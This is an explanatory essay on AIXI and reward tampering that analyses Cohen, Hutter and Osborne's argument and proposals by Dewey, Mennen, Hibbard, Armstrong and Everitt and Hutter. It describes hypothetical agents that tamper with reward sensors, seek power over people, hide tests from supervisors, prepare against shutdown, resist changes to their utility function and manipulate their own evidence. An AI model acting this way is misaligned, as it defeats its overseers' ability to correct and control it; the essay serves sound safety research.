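Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument has six assumptions, which Cohen explains in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The first four lead to the test. The last two concern what the agent does afterwards and why this would endanger people.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what earns points.

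The main objection comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward can shape an agent's behaviour in training without becoming its aim. One of Cohen's interviewers compared this to breeding dogs. If a breeder always breeds from the dog that performs a trick best, later generations will perform it well, but no dog has learned to want a treat. Knowing about a reward also doesn't oblige anyone to seek it. A monk may realize that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because he cares about other things.

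Cohen replied that an agent could hardly become far better than people at earning reward in general without trying to earn it. The interviewer pointed out that evolution selects for reproductive success, yet many people don't pursue it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and learns only from what has happened. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can practise for situations that have not yet occurred.

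AIXI's definition settles this dispute in favour of the reward signal. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward, and AIXI meets this description. Turner's essay is about training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of its environment. It is an objection to treating agents trained this way like AIXI, and doesn't challenge the argument about AIXI itself.

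Assumption 2 is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Such an agent won't always test its hypotheses. Cohen says that if one hypothesis were a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cared only about its next five rewards, it shouldn't bother with a test.

AIXI satisfies this assumption too, but the agent Cohen and Hutter designed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* doesn't. That agent judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any hypothesis it considers plausible enough. In the example with 100 steps, it would value the test at 59.4 and honest work at 60, so it would keep working. AIXI averages over its hypotheses, so the possible total of 100 can outweigh the small loss.

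Assumption 3 is that the agent doesn't start with a very strong bias towards the box hypothesis. Cohen concedes that an agent that only plays chess would probably have such a bias. "Winning at chess earns reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes a planet, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records the result. If the longer description took 1,000 extra bits, AIXI would need more than $2^{1000}$ remaining steps for a test to be worthwhile. But a robot that works among computers and cameras needs a detailed model of them anyway, so the camera hypothesis might add only a few bits.

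The interviewers asked whether the designers could teach the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times in training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a signal for this, such as a button, and that another hypothesis would then fit, namely that reward equals the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated than the original, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether designers could add enough complications to stop the agent from considering such hypotheses.

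Designers could also try to build the bias into AIXI's prior. A version of *Trap* could predict a reward of 0 forever after AIXI interferes with the camera, and if this hypothesis had enough weight, AIXI would leave the camera alone. The designers would avoid writing a reward function, but they would have to define interference in advance, which is also difficult. A definition that mentioned only the camera would leave AIXI free to tamper with the wire, and one that mentioned every piece of equipment would still leave out the people who look after it.

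Assumption 4 is that the agent can test the hypotheses without sacrificing much. Cohen again accepts that chess may be an exception, since a player with about 20 possible moves has no obvious way to cover a camera. A robot that can move around a building has many more options, and Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a test that sacrifices little. He also accepts that a short-sighted agent may have no reason to run the test, because it takes up a larger part of the time the agent cares about. In the table above, an agent with five steps left needs a probability of 23%, compared with 1.5% for an agent with 100.

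The test also has a lower expected reward if people might notice it. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, 100 steps remain, and people might switch AIXI off for good immediately after the test. The test then increases AIXI's expected reward only if the probability of a shutdown is below about 25%. A closely supervised AIXI might therefore behave well, or look for a test that its supervisors would not notice.

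If these four assumptions hold, AIXI will test the camera and then try to control what it sees. This would make AIXI useless for its task but would not necessarily hurt anyone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that it would become dangerous because someone might remove the paper or an asteroid might hit the camera, and AIXI could always use more energy to reduce such risks. Lowering the probability of losing all its reward over the next million steps from one in a million to one in ten million would add about 0.9 to its expected total reward. If AIXI already receives the maximum reward in every step, it has no better use for the energy. In their article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would be left with too little to survive.

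Assumption 5 is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could probably gain this much power. The interviewers objected that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups have tried and failed. They also suggested that the agent could more easily rewrite the part of its own memory that stores the reward. Cohen answered that this would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. He thinks designers might make assumption 5 false by sealing the agent and its operator in a room, as long as the agent pursues only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves.

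Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible. People might have other advanced agents on their side, but Cohen told Hear This Idea that these agents would also take control of their rewards if they could. The most capable agent could offer the others maximum reward forever in exchange for not interfering. When an interviewer suggested giving two agents opposite goals, Cohen called this "a very unstable situation", because either agent might gain an advantage and keep it.

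The argument about human survival is therefore weaker than the argument about wireheading, because it needs two further assumptions about what an agent could achieve in the real world. AIXI's equation guarantees assumptions 1 and 2, but whether assumptions 3 and 4 hold depends on the prior, lifetime and available actions its designers choose.

### Would AIXI take drugs?

Hutter had been more optimistic ten years earlier, in 2012. He asked whether a robot controlled by AIXI would "take drugs", by which he meant hacking its own reward system. He answered "likely no", reasoning that the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small. But he also referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper, which argues for the opposite conclusion. He also asked whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher, but left the question unanswered.

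His reasoning is correct if hacking always leads to the agent being destroyed soon afterwards. Suppose again that a robot has 100 steps left, gets a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work and would get 1 per step after a hack. But this time the robot is destroyed ten steps after the hack, perhaps because it stops charging its battery or its owners switch it off. Hacking at once would then give it a total reward of 10, compared with 60 from honest work.

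But the robot has better options than either of these. It could work for 90 steps and hack its reward for the last ten, when dying no longer reduces its total reward. If it could make itself safe from its owners and secure its own power supply while doing its normal work, it could hack much earlier.

| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Hack at once and stop working after ten steps | 10 |
| Work honestly for all 100 steps | 60 |
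| Work for 90 steps, then hack | 54 + 10 = 64 |
| Work and prepare for 50 steps, then hack safely | 30 + 50 = 80 |

The risk of death therefore gives AIXI a reason to wait and to prepare so that a hack won't kill it. As Ring and Orseau point out, AIXI could change its reward and still see and reason normally. This makes the comparison with drugs misleading, because drugs can impair the people who take them. AIXI could keep charging its battery, and would have a strong reason to, because each extra step would bring another reward of 1.

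Hutter later took the danger more seriously. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) says that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents, because they have an incentive to bypass the task and tamper with the reward sensor. It proposes an agent that instead uses reward to learn a utility function. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter cited the argument about the magic box and wrote that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, "no matter what form of rewards they might choose to administer".

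All of these works use the same equation, but they differ in what they assume AIXI could do and what would happen to it afterwards. Hutter's 2012 guess may be right about a robot that would lose its electricity as soon as its owners became dissatisfied. If the robot could run its own generator and keep its owners away from the switch, the same calculation would lead it to choose the hack.

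## Can AIXI be given a utility function instead?

A robot that maximizes a reward signal has a reason to take over whatever produces the signal. Its designers could instead leave reward out of its percepts and write a utility function into it. The robot would still learn from experience how its environment behaves, but not what to maximize.

Daniel Dewey argued for a change of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Reinforcement learning, he wrote, can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and people have other goals. One alternative he considered, the observation-utility maximizer, predicts percepts as AIXI does but scores each complete history with a fixed function $u$:

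$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} u(a_{1:m}, o_{1:m}) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The utility function $u$ replaces the total reward in AIXI's equation. The programs, their weights and the planning stay the same, except that the programs only have to reproduce observations, not rewards.

### Utilities over histories

Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot set $u$ to the share of camera images in which the floor looks clean. The robot no longer has a teacher to threaten or a button to steal, but it can still raise $u$ by taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera.

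Alex Mennen made this criticism in a 2012 essay, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. A function of the history depends only on what the agent perceives and does, not on what happens outside it. Mennen conceded that including the actions helps a little, because $u$ can assign 0 to any history in which the robot covers its camera. But the list of forbidden actions would have to be complete. If it left out the light switch, the robot could dim the room until the dirt no longer showed. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, called defining utility over perceptions philosophically questionable and compared it to assuming that people care about their perception of their friends and not about the friends themselves.

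Making an agent an observation-utility maximizer also guarantees very little about its behaviour, which depends on the utility function its designers write. For any agent, we can define $u$ to be 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have chosen, and 0 for all others. The observation-utility maximizer with this $u$ behaves exactly like the original agent.

### Is this still a reward maximizer?

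In an online discussion between Tyler and Welch (2011), Curt Welch complained that Dewey was describing reinforcement learning machines without mentioning the field. He argued that any real machine of this kind must contain hardware that calculates the expected utility and other hardware that picks actions to maximize the result. In his view, the second part is then maximizing a reward it gets from the first, and will tamper with the first part if it can.

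Whether this is right depends on how the robot evaluates a plan to tamper. Suppose it could rewrite its stored utility function to return 1 for everything, and would then sit still in a dirty house. If the robot predicts what its hardware will output after the change, the plan scores 1 and the robot will carry it out. If it applies its present function to the predicted future, the plan scores close to 0 because the house is dirty. Dewey's equation uses the second method. Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement will never replace its utility function, provided that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

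A more mathematical version of the objection turns $u$ into a reward. If the last reward is $u$ of the whole history and all earlier rewards are 0, AIXI maximizes the same quantity as the observation-utility maximizer. This is correct as long as something in the environment actually sends that number. But AIXI could still interfere with the sender, while an agent that calculates $u$ itself has no sender to interfere with, so the two agents act the same until interference becomes possible.

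### Utilities over the world behind the percepts

The photograph remains a problem, because it changes the observations that $u$ depends on. Mennen's solution starts from the fact that, in AIXI's model of the world, a program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens, including things the agent never perceives. He therefore moved the utility inside the sum over programs:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

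Suppose the robot has covered its camera with the photograph. In 80% of the surviving programs, by weight, the floor behind the photograph is dirty, and in the other 20% somebody has cleaned it. A utility function over images gives this history a score of 1, while Mennen's gives it 0.2.

The score of 0.2 depends only on the history, because the history determines which programs survive. A function over histories could therefore match this and all of Mennen's other scores by averaging over the surviving programs, so the two kinds of function can produce the same behaviour. But designers would have to write the reasoning from images to floors into a function over histories. With Mennen's function, the agent does that reasoning, and the designers only need to write a rule for rating each possible world.

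That rule is already hard to write, because it has to take any program and work out how much dirt is in the world the program describes. One program might store the floor as a grid of numbers and another as a list of molecules. Suppose the designers want the agent to save a princess, and their rule checks whether a princess gets out of a tower. A world in which the agent finishes a video game may also satisfy the rule, and that takes much less effort than rescuing a princess from a real tower.

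Hibbard's proposal asks less of the designers, because it needs a description that fits only the model the agent actually learns. The agent picks the single most probable program $q$ given its history $h$, and looks there for John Smith or whatever else the designers have described. Since the agent usually can't be certain of the program's hidden state $z$, it averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

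Hibbard tested the idea on two small artificial worlds. In one of them, a variable is randomly set to true or false every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the variable, and it can overwrite its own observations. If utility depended on the observations, the agent would overwrite them to make its predictions look right. But utility depends on the variable in the learned model, and an agent that overwrites its observations loses track of that variable and is right only half the time. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone, which lets it predict correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875.

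In this example the agent avoids deluding itself because it needs information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without observing it, so its utility function gives it no further reason to keep its observations accurate. He also describes his evidence as examples, not a general proof.

In his other example, the agent has to match the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" to a variable in its model. This works because exactly one variable fits. If two did, the phrase would be ambiguous. The matching could also fail if a run of coincidences during training led the agent to a wrong model, for instance one in which a random variable seems to depend on the agent's actions.

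Everitt and Hutter found Hibbard's argument convincing. In their comparison, a chess agent with a utility function tries to reach a winning position on the board, while one that maximizes reward tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward. They added that the problem, "of course, is how to specify u", the utility function.

### Models that survive for the wrong reason

Even a perfect utility function $u$ can fail if the agent applies it to a wrong model of the world. AIXI keeps or discards programs according to how well they predict its percepts. This process does not check whether a program is right about the things $u$ depends on.

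Suppose a robot can throw rubbish over a garden wall and can never see what is on the other side. A program called *Keep* leaves the rubbish in the neighbour's garden. Another, called *Delete*, erases anything that goes over the wall, as some video games do with objects that leave the screen. Both predict the same camera images, but *Delete* is 5 bits shorter, so it has 32 times the weight. The designers assign a utility of 1 to a world without rubbish and 0 to a world with rubbish anywhere, and subtract 0.1 for the energy needed to walk to the bin.

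| Plan | Utility if *Keep* is true | Utility if *Delete* is true | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the rubbish to the bin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Throw it over the wall | 0 | 1 | 32/33, or about 0.97 |

The robot throws the rubbish over the wall. It has no way to test its belief, so that belief will always depend on its prior. Hibbard's version would use only the most probable program, so it would treat *Delete* as certain.

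Rewards give AIXI a check that the utility-based agent lacks, because nothing that agent perceives can correct $u$. A teacher who could see the neighbour's garden would give low marks, and AIXI would discard any program that predicted the wrong marks. The utility-based agent could also learn from the teacher if the teacher complained aloud instead, but only about the state of the garden.

The problem is worse if the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable environments, which would exclude a world containing something as complex as AIXI. Its mixture could still predict percepts about as well as any computable method, because approximations that predict well would keep their weight. But $u$ would then be applied to these approximations, and an approximation can predict every image from a hospital camera without containing any patients.

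### Hypotheses that stop

Replacing the sum of rewards also raises a technical question that AIXI's designers could previously ignore. The mixture has to include programs that never print their next percept, because no algorithm can identify them all. If a quarter of the weight after some history belongs to such programs, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to only 0.75. A distribution whose probabilities can sum to less than 1 is called a semimeasure, and the missing 0.25 is the semimeasure loss.

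The missing probability causes little trouble when the goal is a total of discounted rewards, because a history that stops after ten cycles still has ten rewards to add up. But a utility function defined only on infinite histories assigns no value to one that stops. Wyeth and Hutter therefore had to decide how to interpret the missing probability before they could give AIXI a general utility function.

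On one reading, it is the probability that the agent dies. The program literally describes a world in which the percepts end, and the designers have to specify how good or bad it is for each possible history to end where it does.

On the other reading, the missing probability stands for ignorance. The program has simply failed to predict anything, and the agent has no idea what comes next. Its beliefs then correspond to a whole family of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing quarter among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a plan on this reading with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For non-negative utilities it is

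$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\; db$$

The formula adds up, over all utility levels $b$, the agent's guaranteed probability of reaching at least $b$. The missing probability counts only towards levels that every continuation would reach. The result is the expected utility under the worst distribution in the family.

Suppose a plan leads to a utility of 0.8 with probability 0.5 and a utility of 0.4 with probability 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 of the probability is missing. No continuation could have a utility below 0.1. The agent is then guaranteed a utility of at least 0.1, and it can count on at least 0.4 with probability 0.75 and 0.8 with probability 0.5. The Choquet integral multiplies each increase in utility by the probability of reaching it, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.525. A third option, which Solomonoff proposed for prediction, ignores the programs that stop and scales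 up the rest.

| Treatment of the missing 0.25 | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| Death, if the designers give this ending a utility of 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.525 |
| Scaling up the other programs | 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 |

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the death and ignorance interpretations give the same value for ordinary AIXI when the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which, like death, adds nothing to the total.

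The readings come apart when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward in cycle $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth

$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \;+\; 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \;+\; 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \;+\; \cdots \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}$$

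because the agent has to survive to collect each reward. On the death reading, the safe policy wins. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a gap is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, since the environment has no lower reward. The risky policy then earns at least 1 in each cycle, plus an extra 1 in each cycle that the agent is sure to see, which comes to 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The risky policy now wins, although the method is supposed to be pessimistic.

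Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for treating the gap as a chance of death. They also admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that there might be a better way to scale up the other programs.

### When a best policy exists

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best course of action. The robot that could always get a slightly higher payment by handing in its dust one cycle later had this problem. Mennen gives a version of it, and so do Wyeth and Hutter.

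Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring $u$ to be continuous. Roughly, two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility, so events in the far future can make only a small difference. The dust robot's payments break this rule, because handing in the bag after a million cycles is worth almost 1, while never handing it in is worth 0. If $u$ is continuous, an optimal policy always exists. Mennen proved a similar result for his own agent. For designers who don't want to require continuity, he suggested choosing a tiny margin at the start, picking any policy within that margin of the best achievable value, and following it forever.

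The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If $u$ is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. Its estimates rise towards the true value, though nobody can tell how close they are. This is not always possible on the death reading. If rewards run from −1 to 0, for instance, a program typically has to approximate the value from above. The agent is still not computable on the ignorance reading, and the result doesn't directly improve on the near-optimal version of AIXI that Leike and Hutter had already shown to be limit-computable.

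### Why rewards below zero make death attractive

Standard AIXI has no utility function for endings, but it behaves as if it had one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved that the semimeasure loss affects a reward-maximizing agent exactly as a chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0 would. The reward is 0 because a missing percept adds nothing to the total, not because anyone chose that number.

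Suppose an agent knows its environment, has ten cycles left and earns a reward of 0.6 in each. Living is worth 6 and dying at once is worth 0, so it stays alive. Now subtract 1 from every reward. The agent earns −0.4 per cycle, so living is worth −4. Dying is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no percept and so has no reward to reduce. The agent will therefore take any action that is certain to kill it immediately. Martin and colleagues proved that, for any bounded rewards, an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death if anything better is available, and one with negative rewards seeks it.

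The same shift makes no difference to an agent that can't die, since it lowers the value of every plan equally. To keep the choice of scale from mattering, designers can model death as a state with its own reward and shift that reward along with the others. In the example, being dead would then give a reward of −1 per cycle, or −10 in total, and the agent would prefer to live.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it also has to estimate how likely it is to die. Its evidence is biased because it can observe its survival but never its death. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that every cycle carries a 10% risk of death and that there is no risk. If it survives 20 cycles, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to about 11%, and after 50 cycles to about 0.5%, even if that hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for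 the actions it takes, goes to zero in every computable environment. An AIXI that never walks off a cliff may still believe that the fall would kill it, because surviving on level ground gives it no evidence about cliffs.

They suggested that negative rewards might make an agent safer, because an agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They conceded that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

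### Utilities without an upper limit

Many goals people care about have no obvious maximum. If saving one life is good, saving two seems twice as good, and so on without end. De Blanc showed that an agent like AIXI cannot use an unbounded utility function of this kind.

The trouble comes from short programs that describe enormous numbers. Suppose that for every length $n$ there is one program of $n$ bits in which the agent's screen shows $4^n$ lives saved. Its weight is $2^{-n}$, so it contributes $2^{-n} \times 4^n = 2^n$ to the expected number of lives, and the sum of these contributions is infinite. In de Blanc's proof, the numbers grow faster than any computable function, while the prior probabilities shrink at a computable rate. Infinitely many of the numbers are therefore large enough to outweigh their small probabilities, whatever policy the agent follows and whatever it has already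 seen.

If utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, every policy has infinite expected utility. If it has no limit in either direction, expected utility is undefined. Either way, the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

De Blanc's theorem concerns agents with an endless future. An agent with a fixed lifetime and finitely many percepts has only finitely many histories, so its expected utility is finite. Ordinary AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards stay within fixed limits and its lifetime or discount keeps their total finite. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition has the same effect, since a continuous function on their space of histories always has a maximum. Designers who want an immortal agent to save lives must therefore decide at what point further lives add almost nothing to its utility.

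### Which goals can rewards express?

These difficulties might be worth accepting if a utility function could capture goals that rewards can't. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the opposite. His reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true. They have since published a version of the main proof for the proof checker Lean.

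They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between them. Four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in economics, guarantee that some utility function represents these preferences:

- The preferences cover every pair of options, though they may rank two options equally.
- They never run in a circle.
- If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the alternative is the same in both cases.
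- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Any goal that meets these conditions can also be expressed as a sum of rewards, if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change in utility it causes. If the utility of a house rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.4, the rewards are 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to the overall improvement of 0.2. AIXI's environment can base rewards on the whole history, so a reward process with a perfect memory could give AIXI any of these goals.

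Most work in reinforcement learning uses simpler rewards that depend only on the latest step, which can express less. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that no such reward can express certain tasks, and gave efficient methods for checking whether a particular task is one of them. Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen and then the bathroom. It should use the red cloth in one room and the blue cloth in the other, but it doesn't matter which room gets which. In the bathroom, blue must then earn more than red if the robot used red in the kitchen, and less than red if it used blue. A reward that depends only on the bathroom and the cloth used there can't do both. Bowling and colleagues identified the additional condition that rules out such cases. Under this condition, putting the same event in front of two histories may shrink the difference in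 value between them by some factor, but may not reverse it.

Other goals violate the first four conditions, and then a utility function is no better than a reward. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its risk of an accident at or below 1%. A fast route has a risk of 2% and a slow route has none, so the slow one is better. But if a coin flip decides whether the taxi makes the trip at all, the fast route's overall risk falls to 1%, and the fast route becomes better. The preference reverses even though the other outcome of the flip, staying in the garage, is the same for both routes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about values that people consider impossible to compare or to measure on a common scale, since anyone who turns them into rewards has already decided that they can be compared.

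Replacing reward with utility therefore doesn't give AIXI a wider choice of goals, at least if the reward process can remember everything relevant. It moves the evaluation out of the environment, where AIXI could interfere with it, and into the agent's own definition. But the designers then have to write the evaluation by hand before the agent has learned anything. A person who inspects the floor only has to recognize a clean one, while the author of a utility function has to specify what counts as dirt in any model the agent might learn, how much dirt is as bad as a broken vase, and how much utility to assign to the agent's own death.

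Mistakes are also harder to fix in a utility function. If the designers forget about vases, the teacher of a reward-based robot can start deducting marks after the first one breaks, but the designers of a utility-based robot have to change $u$ inside the robot. The robot will judge that plan by its current utility function, which gives vases no value and treats time spent caring for them as wasted. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, due to the same property that stops it from corrupting its own goal.

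## Can reward serve as evidence about an unknown goal?

Designers who write a utility function must know the goal in advance, while an agent that maximizes reward may take control of whatever produces the reward. Daniel Dewey proposed a third kind of agent in *Learning What to Value*. His value learner is uncertain which utility function is correct, and it treats its experience, including any reward, as evidence about this.

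*Superintelligence 21*, part of an online guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with an owner who often calls an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat it as evidence of what the owner wants.

In symbols, the value learner's choice in cycle $k$ is

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\;\sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$$

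where $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ runs over the complete histories that could follow. The first probability is an ordinary prediction, for which the agent can use AIXI's universal prior. The second, $P(u \mid h)$, is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function, given everything in that history. AIXI's equation has no counterpart to this second probability. AIXI predicts how much reward will come and adds it up, without asking what the reward stands for.

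The agent judges each future by what it will have learned by then. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online reply to Dewey, explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. Suppose the owner is equally likely to be at home or at work, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the owner is reduces the value by 0.1. If the drone used its present beliefs, it would value a delivery to either place at 0.5, even in a future where it had found out where the owner was, so finding out would appear to lower the value to 0.4. Dewey's formula uses the beliefs the drone will have after finding out, which gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

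The same reply points out that the inner sum, $\sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$, is itself a function of the history. A value learner is therefore a utility maximizer with a fixed utility function, which its designers specify by writing down what counts as evidence for each goal instead of the goal itself. If they tell the agent to believe whatever people say they want, it may have a reason to change what people say. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining that the agent has a magic button that can rewrite human brains. The design is faulty if pressing the button would raise the agent's expected utility.

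### Agents that avoid the answer

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied this problem using an agent that thinks its purpose is equally likely to be baking cakes or causing deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which purpose is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because a half chance of 3 has an expected value of 1.5, while the cake's half chance of 1 has an expected value of only 0.5.

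| How the agent judges the outcome | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present beliefs about values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its later beliefs, when either answer is equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its later beliefs, when it knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent makes the same mistake as the drone that saw no use in finding its owner. Dewey's method of judging by later beliefs corrects this in the second row, but in the third row the agent still avoids asking. It knows the answer would be "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it is told, and an agent with split values expects a higher score.

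Armstrong's remedy is that an agent which knows what its values will be should have them already. He called this "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbf{E}\bigl[P(u) \text{ after } a\bigr] = P(u)$$

The agent can still learn. If both answers are equally likely, asking will move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average of those two values is still 0.5. In the third row, asking would be certain to move it from 0.5 to 1, which the rule forbids.

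Armstrong found that even this is not enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one product or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it starts. It expects to score 1.5. Then it learns that a reliable source is about to say, "The right one is the hard one." After hearing this, it would always make the product it can make only one of, and score 1. The agent would therefore rather not hear the message, even though the probability of "cake" stays at 0.5 throughout. Armstrong therefore required the rule to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are hard to make. He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement.

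He described an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values because its score is adjusted to offset each change. If it expects 10 from its old utility function and 4 from its new one, it scores itself by the new function plus 6. It then gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But it also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers such changes, and for a tiny gain now it would sacrifice anything that it will value only after the change.

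### True utility, inner reward and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter applied Armstrong's rule to reward in their 2016 paper and called the result value reinforcement learning. Their model has a single step. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. A teacher, or "principal", has a true utility function $u^*$ that the agent doesn't know, and gives the state an inner reward, $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives only the observed reward, $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ describes how the agent's sensor changes the inner reward in that state. A working sensor leaves it unchanged, but a sensor that the agent has tampered with might turn every number into 1. In a chess game, $u^*$ is the judge's rule for scoring positions, $\check r$ is the score the judge gives, and $r$ is the score that reaches the agent.

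The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- $B$ covers the physical world. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. $B$ takes tampering into account, so it gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 if the sensor can only show 1.
- $C$ covers the goal. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. $C$ treats every observed reward as if it came straight from the teacher.

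After observing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent discards every utility function for which $u(s)$ is not $r$ and keeps the relative weights of the others. This gives the updated probabilities $C(u \mid s,r)$. Under these updated beliefs, the average utility of the state is

$$\bar u(s,r) = \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

and the value of an action is the average of this over the states and rewards that might follow:

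$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\,\bar u(s,r)$$

This looks like an agent that cares about the world and uses reward only as evidence. Everitt and Hutter proved that it behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. Every utility function that survives a reward of $r$ gives the state the value $r$, so their average, $\bar u(s,r)$, is also $r$, whatever their weights. The formula becomes

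$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\,r$$

which is the expected reward.

### How a chess player can profit from losing

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also set its reward sensor to always show 1. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The correct one assigns −1 to a loss and has probability 2/3, while the other assigns +1 to a loss and has probability 1/3.

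If the agent loses and fixes the sensor at 1, it will certainly observe a reward of 1 after a loss. Only the second utility function fits that observation, so its probability rises to 1. That function values losing at 1, so the action scores 1. The neutral position scores 0, so the agent loses on purpose, arranging its own evidence so that it will come to believe its goal is one that is easy to achieve.

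This works only if it loses. Neither utility function gives the neutral position a value of 1, so a reward of 1 there would contradict both.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions for which the two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r \text{ and every state } s \text{ that } a \text{ could lead to}$$

An action is consistency preserving if $B$ and $C$ assign the same probability to each reward that could follow it. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it only 1/3, so the constraint excludes the action that leads to this outcome.

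| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
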